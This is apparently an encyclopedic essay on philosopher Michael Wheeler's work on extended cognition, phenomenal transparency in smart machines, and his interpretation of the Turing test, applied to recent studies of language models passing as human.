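In *There is no argument that the mind extends*, Coleman (2011) objects that the parity principle has an internalist rival, and that we can't choose between them without first deciding whether minds can extend. A theory that was neutral about location would avoid this problem. Wheeler argues in his 2011 paper that we need such a theory, but he does not provide one.

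### Why coupling is not enough

Critics often accuse supporters of extended cognition of treating a tool as part of a mind just because the two are closely coupled, with each affecting the other. Wheeler largely agrees that such coupling does not by itself make the tool part of the mind. In the slides for a 2013 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition*, he returned to the steam-engine governor that he had written about as a student.

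Anthony Chemero had argued that some coupled systems cannot be modelled as separate parts, and that we can legitimately treat each of these as a single cognitive system. A steam engine and the governor that regulates its speed are coupled in this way, but Wheeler pointed out that we can still tell the engine's speed from the angle of the governor's arms. Similarly, a person and her surroundings might form one system in which only the person thinks.

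He made a similar reply to Clark, who had stressed that people's own words and gestures feed back into their thinking. Wheeler said that such a loop may greatly improve someone's thinking without every part of the loop being cognitive. Other supporters of extended cognition, such as John Sutton and Richard Menary, emphasise that brains and tools do different things and complement each other. In *Breaking the Waves*, a chapter in a 2019 book about Clark's work, Wheeler answers that these differences make it easier to treat the tool as a mere aid. He also thinks the burden of proof is on his own side, because researchers have a long record of success in explaining thought by what happens in the head.

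To meet that burden, Wheeler looks for a mark of the cognitive and then checks what has it. His example comes from the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system is necessary for general intelligence and, if suitably organised, sufficient for it. Such a system is roughly a machine that combines and rearranges symbols according to their structure. Wheeler considered a more modest version of the proposal that applies only to abilities such as mathematical reasoning.

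William Bechtel had suggested that people reason in mathematics and logic by using neural networks in their heads together with symbols on the page. The networks recognise patterns, and the written symbols supply the structure the networks lack. Bechtel seems to have thought that only the networks were cognitive. Wheeler argued that the networks and the symbols together make up a physical symbol system. If being such a system is what makes something cognitive, the marks on the page are part of the thinking. The example also answers Clark, because Newell and Simon meant their theory of physical symbol systems to explain what happens in the brain, yet here it supports the view that the mind extends beyond the brain.

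Wheeler did not claim that the theory is true, and he accepted that someone would have to show that the networks, perhaps with the help of hand movements, perform the function of the system's rules. So he has shown that a theory about brains need not confine the mind to the head, but not that anyone's mind extends beyond it. His borrowing from Newell and Simon is a little surprising, since their work belongs to the orthodox tradition he had criticised for years, but he had been willing to leave offline thinking of this kind, such as mathematics and logic, to that tradition.

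### Conscious experience

Otto's belief about the museum does not have to be conscious. Functionalists find phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to see red or feel pain, much harder to explain than beliefs like this. In 2010 Wheeler remarked that extending functionalism beyond the skin at least does not make this problem worse.

By 2015 Wheeler was asking whether the machinery of experience itself might extend into the world. *Extended Consciousness* examines two arguments that it does. The first draws on sensory substitution, in which a device lets one sense partly replace another, as when a blind person uses touch to explore the surroundings in a way that normally requires sight. The second draws on sensorimotor contingency theory, which explains perceptual experience by the ways in which sensation changes as a person moves. On this theory, experience is a relation between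 a person and the world, which may suggest that its machinery is partly in the world too. Wheeler concluded that neither argument is decisive, which leaves open whether consciousness extends. Someone could therefore accept extended memory without accepting extended experience.

### Culture, history and an unfinished book

Wheeler and Clark's second joint paper, *Culture, Embodiment and Genes* (2008), was about how culture fits with biology, and tried to bring together two approaches. Researchers who emphasise embodiment tend to stress how much inherited tools and practices change the problems that a brain has to solve. Evolutionary psychologists tend to stress that the brain is adapted to an ancestral environment, and that this has left it with limitations and biases.

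Wheeler and Clark relied mainly on niche construction, the process by which living things choose and partly create the conditions they live in. They also kept more nuanced versions of two ideas from evolutionary psychology: that the mind contains specialised modules, and that evolution produced a universal human nature. They called the result a "triple helix" model, because culture, embodiment and genes combine to make people what they are.

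Wheeler later applied these interests to history. The University of Stirling's *Mind and Knowledge* page lists the History of Distributed Cognition project, which the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded from 2014 to 2018. Distributed cognition is a broad term for thinking spread across brain, body and world. Wheeler's work on the project included editing two volumes from 2019, which Philosophie.ch's *Michael Wheeler* bibliography lists as *Distributed Cognition in Medieval and Renaissance Culture*, with Miranda Anderson, and *Distributed Cognition in Enlightenment and Romantic Culture*, with Anderson and George Rousseau. A follow-on grant in 2019–20 helped create *The Extended Mind*, an exhibition of work by twelve artists. It drew 3,500 visitors and included workshops for groups such as schoolchildren and maximum-security prisoners.

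He had also planned a book of his own. Draft chapters were online in 2008 under the title *Extended X: Recarving the Biological and Cognitive Joints of Nature*. Stirling's publication record still lists *The Extended Cognition Hypothesis* as the second chapter of a draft book on the extended mind, probably the same one. Wheeler does not appear to have published the book.

### From Otto to language models

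Philosophers have since asked whether an artificial system could be extended in the way Otto is supposed to be. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), working without Wheeler, tested the idea in *ChatGPT, extended* on a system they had built called Digital Andy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt for one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model therefore draws on Clark's writings without further training, rather as Otto draws on his notebook.

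The researchers asked the model twenty questions with and without the database. When they asked who Otto was, the model with its ordinary prompt and no database commented on the Germanic origins of the name. With the database, it correctly described the thought experiment. But it also answered correctly without the database when the prompt told it to impersonate Clark, so it had probably learned this in its original training. Otto, however, needs his notebook because he can't remember the address. He also decides when to look something up, whereas the app started every search for Digital Andy. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

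These differences do not necessarily apply to every language model. Even in these tests the database was not always redundant, since the model gave a good answer about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app searched the writings paragraph by paragraph. A model that starts searches on its own would be more like Otto in the other respect.

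## Smart machines and the Turing test

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but he wrote it himself. From 2018, Wheeler asked whether people should rely in the same unreflective way on devices that classify things for them. In 2020, he also examined what Alan Turing thought would make a machine intelligent.

### Tools that disappear

In *The reappearing tool* (2018), Wheeler questioned a common ideal in the design of technology. He revised and extended the argument in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, which was published in French in 2023 as *Entre la transparence et l'intrusion des machines intelligentes*. Both papers concern phenomenological transparency, the way a tool drops out of its user's awareness during smooth, skilled use. Heidegger's hammer is the usual example. Wheeler adds a blind person's cane, an example from the French phenomenologist Maurice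 Merleau-Ponty. A practised user is aware of the things the cane touches and not of the cane, much as a sighted person is aware of the street and not of her eyes.

In debates about artificial intelligence, people usually call a system transparent when someone understands how it works. A device can also be transparent in the sense that its user doesn't notice it while using it. Wheeler stresses that a device can be transparent in either sense without the other. An engineer may know exactly how a phone works and still be unable to ignore it when it breaks, while someone with no idea how it works may use it without noticing it.

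Wheeler concluded only that nobody had shown that smart devices can't disappear in use, meaning that their users stop noticing them. His argument needs nothing stronger. He mentioned the North Sense, a wearable device that vibrates when its owner faces magnetic north, which some users report they stop noticing. But the North Sense only vibrates, and one might object that a device could never go unnoticed while doing something as sophisticated as reasoning. Wheeler replied that our own brains classify and infer all the time without our being aware of it. Phones, unlike brains, are outside the body, but so are hammers, and hammers can disappear in use.

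### The supermarket trolley

Designers often aim for tools that nobody notices. Wheeler cited the well-known web design guide *Don't Make Me Think* and the philosopher Alva Noë's remark that if you notice a doorknob, its design may be bad. He thought this ideal was risky for devices that use deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from examples how to classify things.

His evidence was a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. As Wheeler describes it, a network had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. The researchers altered some car pictures so slightly that people could see no difference, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Wheeler took this to show that such networks sometimes categorize things differently from us.

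He applied the point to a supermarket trolley. Researchers had already described a real one, the iCart, with a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to. It changed what shoppers did. Wheeler imagined a later version that learned its categories by deep learning and showed them as colours. A regular user would soon respond to the colours without thinking about them. Sometimes the network would put a product in a category she would have rejected, and she would buy it without noticing the disagreement. She would only take home a few unhealthy snacks, but people also use artificial intelligence to help with medical diagnoses and financial decisions, where an unnoticed disagreement could do real harm.

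Szegedy's team searched for changes to pictures that would fool the network, so their study doesn't show how often a network would misclassify ordinary packets on a shelf. Wheeler acknowledged that designers could train networks on altered pictures, but he expected other pictures to keep fooling them. By the mid-2020s, such training had made networks harder to fool, but altered pictures could still fool them.

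The argument doesn't really depend on altered pictures, though, because any mistake by the network or a printed label in the wrong colour would mislead the shopper just as well. Deep learning makes the problem worse because often nobody can say why the network chose the colour it did.

### Between unnoticed and intrusive

Wheeler thought the obvious remedy, making smart devices demand attention, would often be a mistake, partly because of a 2020 study by Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers. They added a conversational assistant to Tableau, a program that lets non-experts turn data into charts with a few clicks. Tableau will draw any kind of chart that fits the data, including unhelpful ones, so the assistant prompted users to think about which chart they wanted. The users believed the assistant was automatic, but a hidden person was running it.

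Reicherts and Rogers concluded that conversation suits new or open-ended tasks, while clicking suits familiar ones. Wheeler took this to mean that interruption can be good design, but that a tool for a familiar task should normally not interrupt its user. Shopping is a familiar task, so the ideal trolley would rarely interrupt, but that kind of trolley is also the most likely to mislead shoppers without their noticing. Interrupting them would also be of limited use if the trolley couldn't explain the network's reasoning. Wheeler suspected that complaints would have little effect when deep learning so often outperforms human experts.

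His own proposal came from Heidegger's discussion of signs. A driver heading for Edinburgh Castle, for example, can notice a road sign pointing right without interrupting her driving. If she thought the castle was to the left, she can wonder whether the sign is wrong. Wheeler wanted smart devices to work like this, somewhere between the hammer that goes unnoticed and the broken one that stops the work. He called this the "sweet spot", adapting the term from a 2013 study by Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues.

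That study was about another trolley, for which the researchers built a clip-on device that scanned products. The number of lights showed how far a product had travelled, their colour showed whether it was organic, and a simple face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device was easy to use and did not disturb them, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they checked more alternatives.

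Wheeler admitted that his proposal was speculative. The study suggests that a device can make shoppers think without getting in their way. It doesn't show that they would notice when the device is wrong, which a solution to his problem requires. The driver can question the road sign because she has her own idea of where the castle is, but a shopper who has no idea how far a jar of honey has travelled may look carefully at the lights and still believe them when they are wrong.

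The remedy also requires a user. With a self-driving car, there may be nobody to notice that the network has failed to recognise a pedestrian. Wheeler thought that such disagreements raise the question of whether we should be comfortable giving these machines control at all. He took up that question in "Autonomy", his chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020).

Wheeler had already noted an awkward consequence for the extended mind in 2018. Some philosophers hold that a tool can count as part of someone's thinking only if the person stops noticing it while using it. If they are right, a designer who makes a device noticeable for safety's sake also prevents it from becoming part of the user's mind. Wheeler had therefore found a safety reason not to want some extended minds, though he had defended the idea for years.

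### What the two senses leave out

In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart quote and develop Wheeler's distinction. They call his first sense transparency-in-use, or seeing through a device to the task. They contrast it with reflective transparency, or seeing into the device, which they divide into three kinds. Information transparency covers how a system handles information, including its algorithms and training data. Material transparency covers its physical side, including the energy it uses and the working conditions of the people who make it. Transformational transparency concerns hidden changes in the user. For example, people who rely on satellite navigation may become worse at finding their own way.

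Transformational transparency matters most for Wheeler's proposal. After years of following the trolley's colours, a shopper might no longer know enough about food to doubt them. She would still notice the display, but this would no longer protect her. An engineer could understand the trolley perfectly without knowing that this had happened. Wheeler's two senses of transparency are enough to explain how the trolley could mislead someone, but a designer who wanted Wheeler's solution to last would also have to study how the trolley changes its users.

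### Turing's game and the concept of red

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, describes the game as having two stages. In the first, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. In the second, a computer takes the man's part and pretends to be human, while a human tries to help the interrogator. The computer passes if the interrogator is wrong at least as often in the second stage as in the first.

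*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists three accounts of what Turing had in mind. On the behaviourist account, thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the inductive account, success in the imitation game is evidence of something further, such as a resemblance to the relevant features of a thinking brain. The third account comes from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who noticed that Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept" in a 1948 report. Turing explained that whether we regard something as intelligent depends "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. Proudfoot concluded that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent concept, one whose application depends on how certain observers respond under certain conditions.

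Wheeler sets out the general idea as a formula. A concept F is response-dependent if we can know the following without investigating the world:

*Something is F if and only if observers of kind O, in conditions C, would judge that it is F.*

Many philosophers think a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. This is informative only if we can describe the observers and conditions independently of what is red. If "people with normal sight" meant "people who are always right about what is red", the claim would be trivially true.

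In Proudfoot's version for intelligence, a computer is intelligent *if*, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics. Proudfoot leaves out "only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. "In the actual world" rules out imaginary machines, such as one with a stored reply for every possible conversation. An "average" interrogator is not an expert on machines. This reading has the advantage of explaining why Turing's test has an interrogator, since a behaviourist could simply have given the computer a list of tasks.

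### Wheeler's case against Proudfoot

Wheeler agreed that Turing had a response-dependent concept in mind, but distinguished two models of how such concepts work, one of which he called the transparency model. "Transparency" here does not mean that users stop noticing a tool or that they understand how a device works.

On the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response. If red works this way, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. Wheeler's example of the other model, the reference-fixing model, is water. People first picked water out by how it looks, feels and tastes, but its chemical structure settles what counts as water. A liquid made of something else would therefore not be water even if it seemed just like it, and a sample of H₂O would still be water even if it didn't look or taste like it.

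Proudfoot had declined to say which model fitted Turing's view, because she thought the question anachronistic. Wheeler argued that she had chosen one without admitting it. She held that no facts about a machine's inner computations could show that it was intelligent. That makes sense on the transparency model, but on the reference-fixing model such facts could settle the matter. Wheeler thought Turing's view fitted the reference-fixing model. On this reading, the hidden nature of intelligence would be some way of organising computation that could exist in different materials, as functionalists believe.

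His best argument is about experts on machines, whom Turing did not want as interrogators because he had observed that people stop calling a process thinking once they see how it works. But Turing surely thought that an expert who denied a machine's intelligence for this reason was mistaken. On the reference-fixing model, she can be wrong about the machine itself, whereas on the transparency model her only mistake is disagreeing with people who know less than she does.

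Wheeler is right to find it uncomfortable that the expert is disqualified by knowing too much. A defender of the transparency model might reply that we already treat colour this way, since we don't let a colour-blind person's judgement settle what is red, but colour-blind people lack an ability that others have.

He also thought the transparency model risked circularity, because it explains intelligence through judgements that themselves require intelligence. He pointed out that the reference-fixing model lets us change our minds about a machine that passes the test if we later discover that it works in the wrong way. These are reasons to prefer the reference-fixing model, but not evidence that Turing held it. Wheeler quotes no passage in which Turing says that a hidden nature ultimately determines whether something is intelligent.

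In a note to *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) acknowledges Wheeler's objection that she assumes one version of response-dependence, but she leaves her reply to another paper, then forthcoming. Most of the article is about other critics, including some who think Turing used "emotional" to mean biased.

Proudfoot makes an argument that Wheeler needs to answer. Turing said that our state of mind matters as much as the properties of the machine. Proudfoot infers that no property of the machine, explicitly including its computational structure, is enough for thinking by itself. On Wheeler's reading, the right structure is enough in the end, and our responses only help us to find it. It is then hard to see how our responses could matter as much as the machine's properties.

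Wheeler cannot easily reply that Turing was describing what we *regard* as intelligent rather than what *is* intelligent, because he suggested reading "regard" as "rightly regard" to get a response-dependent concept from Turing's sentence.

### Language models as a test case

What follows applies Wheeler's distinction to language models, which his paper does not discuss. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a study in which interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. Dolan (2026) reports the results of the published version in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. When the researchers told it only that it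 was taking part in a Turing test, the figure fell to 36%. In a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators took GPT-5, playing a character, for the human 59% of the time.

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got a very different result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit and also ran games between men and women, as Turing had described. There were 37 usable games of each type. All but one participant correctly identified the machine. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators also spotted an older model, GPT-4o, most of the time.

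Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman, so they lacked Turing's own standard of comparison. Running it probably wouldn't have changed the result for GPT-4.5, which would have fallen short only if the men had fooled the interrogators more than 73% of the time.

If GPT-4.5 passed, then on the transparency model it is intelligent, and no later discovery about its workings could show otherwise. Its poor score without the character would not count against it, since Proudfoot's condition allows intelligent machines to fail. On the reference-fixing model, the pass is provisional, because researchers would still have to find out whether the network has the kind of organisation that makes something intelligent.

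That fits how many people react when a chatbot passes for human. They are impressed, but want to know what is going on inside it. However, there is no agreed account of what to look for. An account based on human brains would probably favour brains, as Clark had warned Wheeler. If researchers also included language models among their examples, they would be assuming the answer.

The interrogators tended to pick as human whoever made small spelling mistakes, didn't know things or sounded informal. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If so, the interrogators' responses may not identify intelligence at all. Wheeler's version allows for this, since we can withdraw the verdict later, but it makes the test less useful. Turing wanted to replace a vague question with one that a game could answer, and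 on Wheeler's reading the game leaves much of the vague question unanswered.

### How little he has said about recent AI

Wheeler has said little publicly about language models. He discussed his paper on smart machines in a recorded talk for Faculti (2023), but neither that paper nor the one on Turing mentions language models. He also recorded a conversation with Parvizi-Wayne called "Existentialism and Artificial Intelligence". The host planned to ask whether language models are embedded in language as people are embedded in the world, and whether recent progress had changed Wheeler's views, but Wheeler's answers can't be inferred from these questions.

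In his published work on artificial intelligence, Wheeler worries about devices that influence people without their noticing, and about giving machines control where their mistakes could hurt someone. Neither the smart-machines paper nor the Turing paper takes a position on whether more advanced systems could threaten humanity as a whole.
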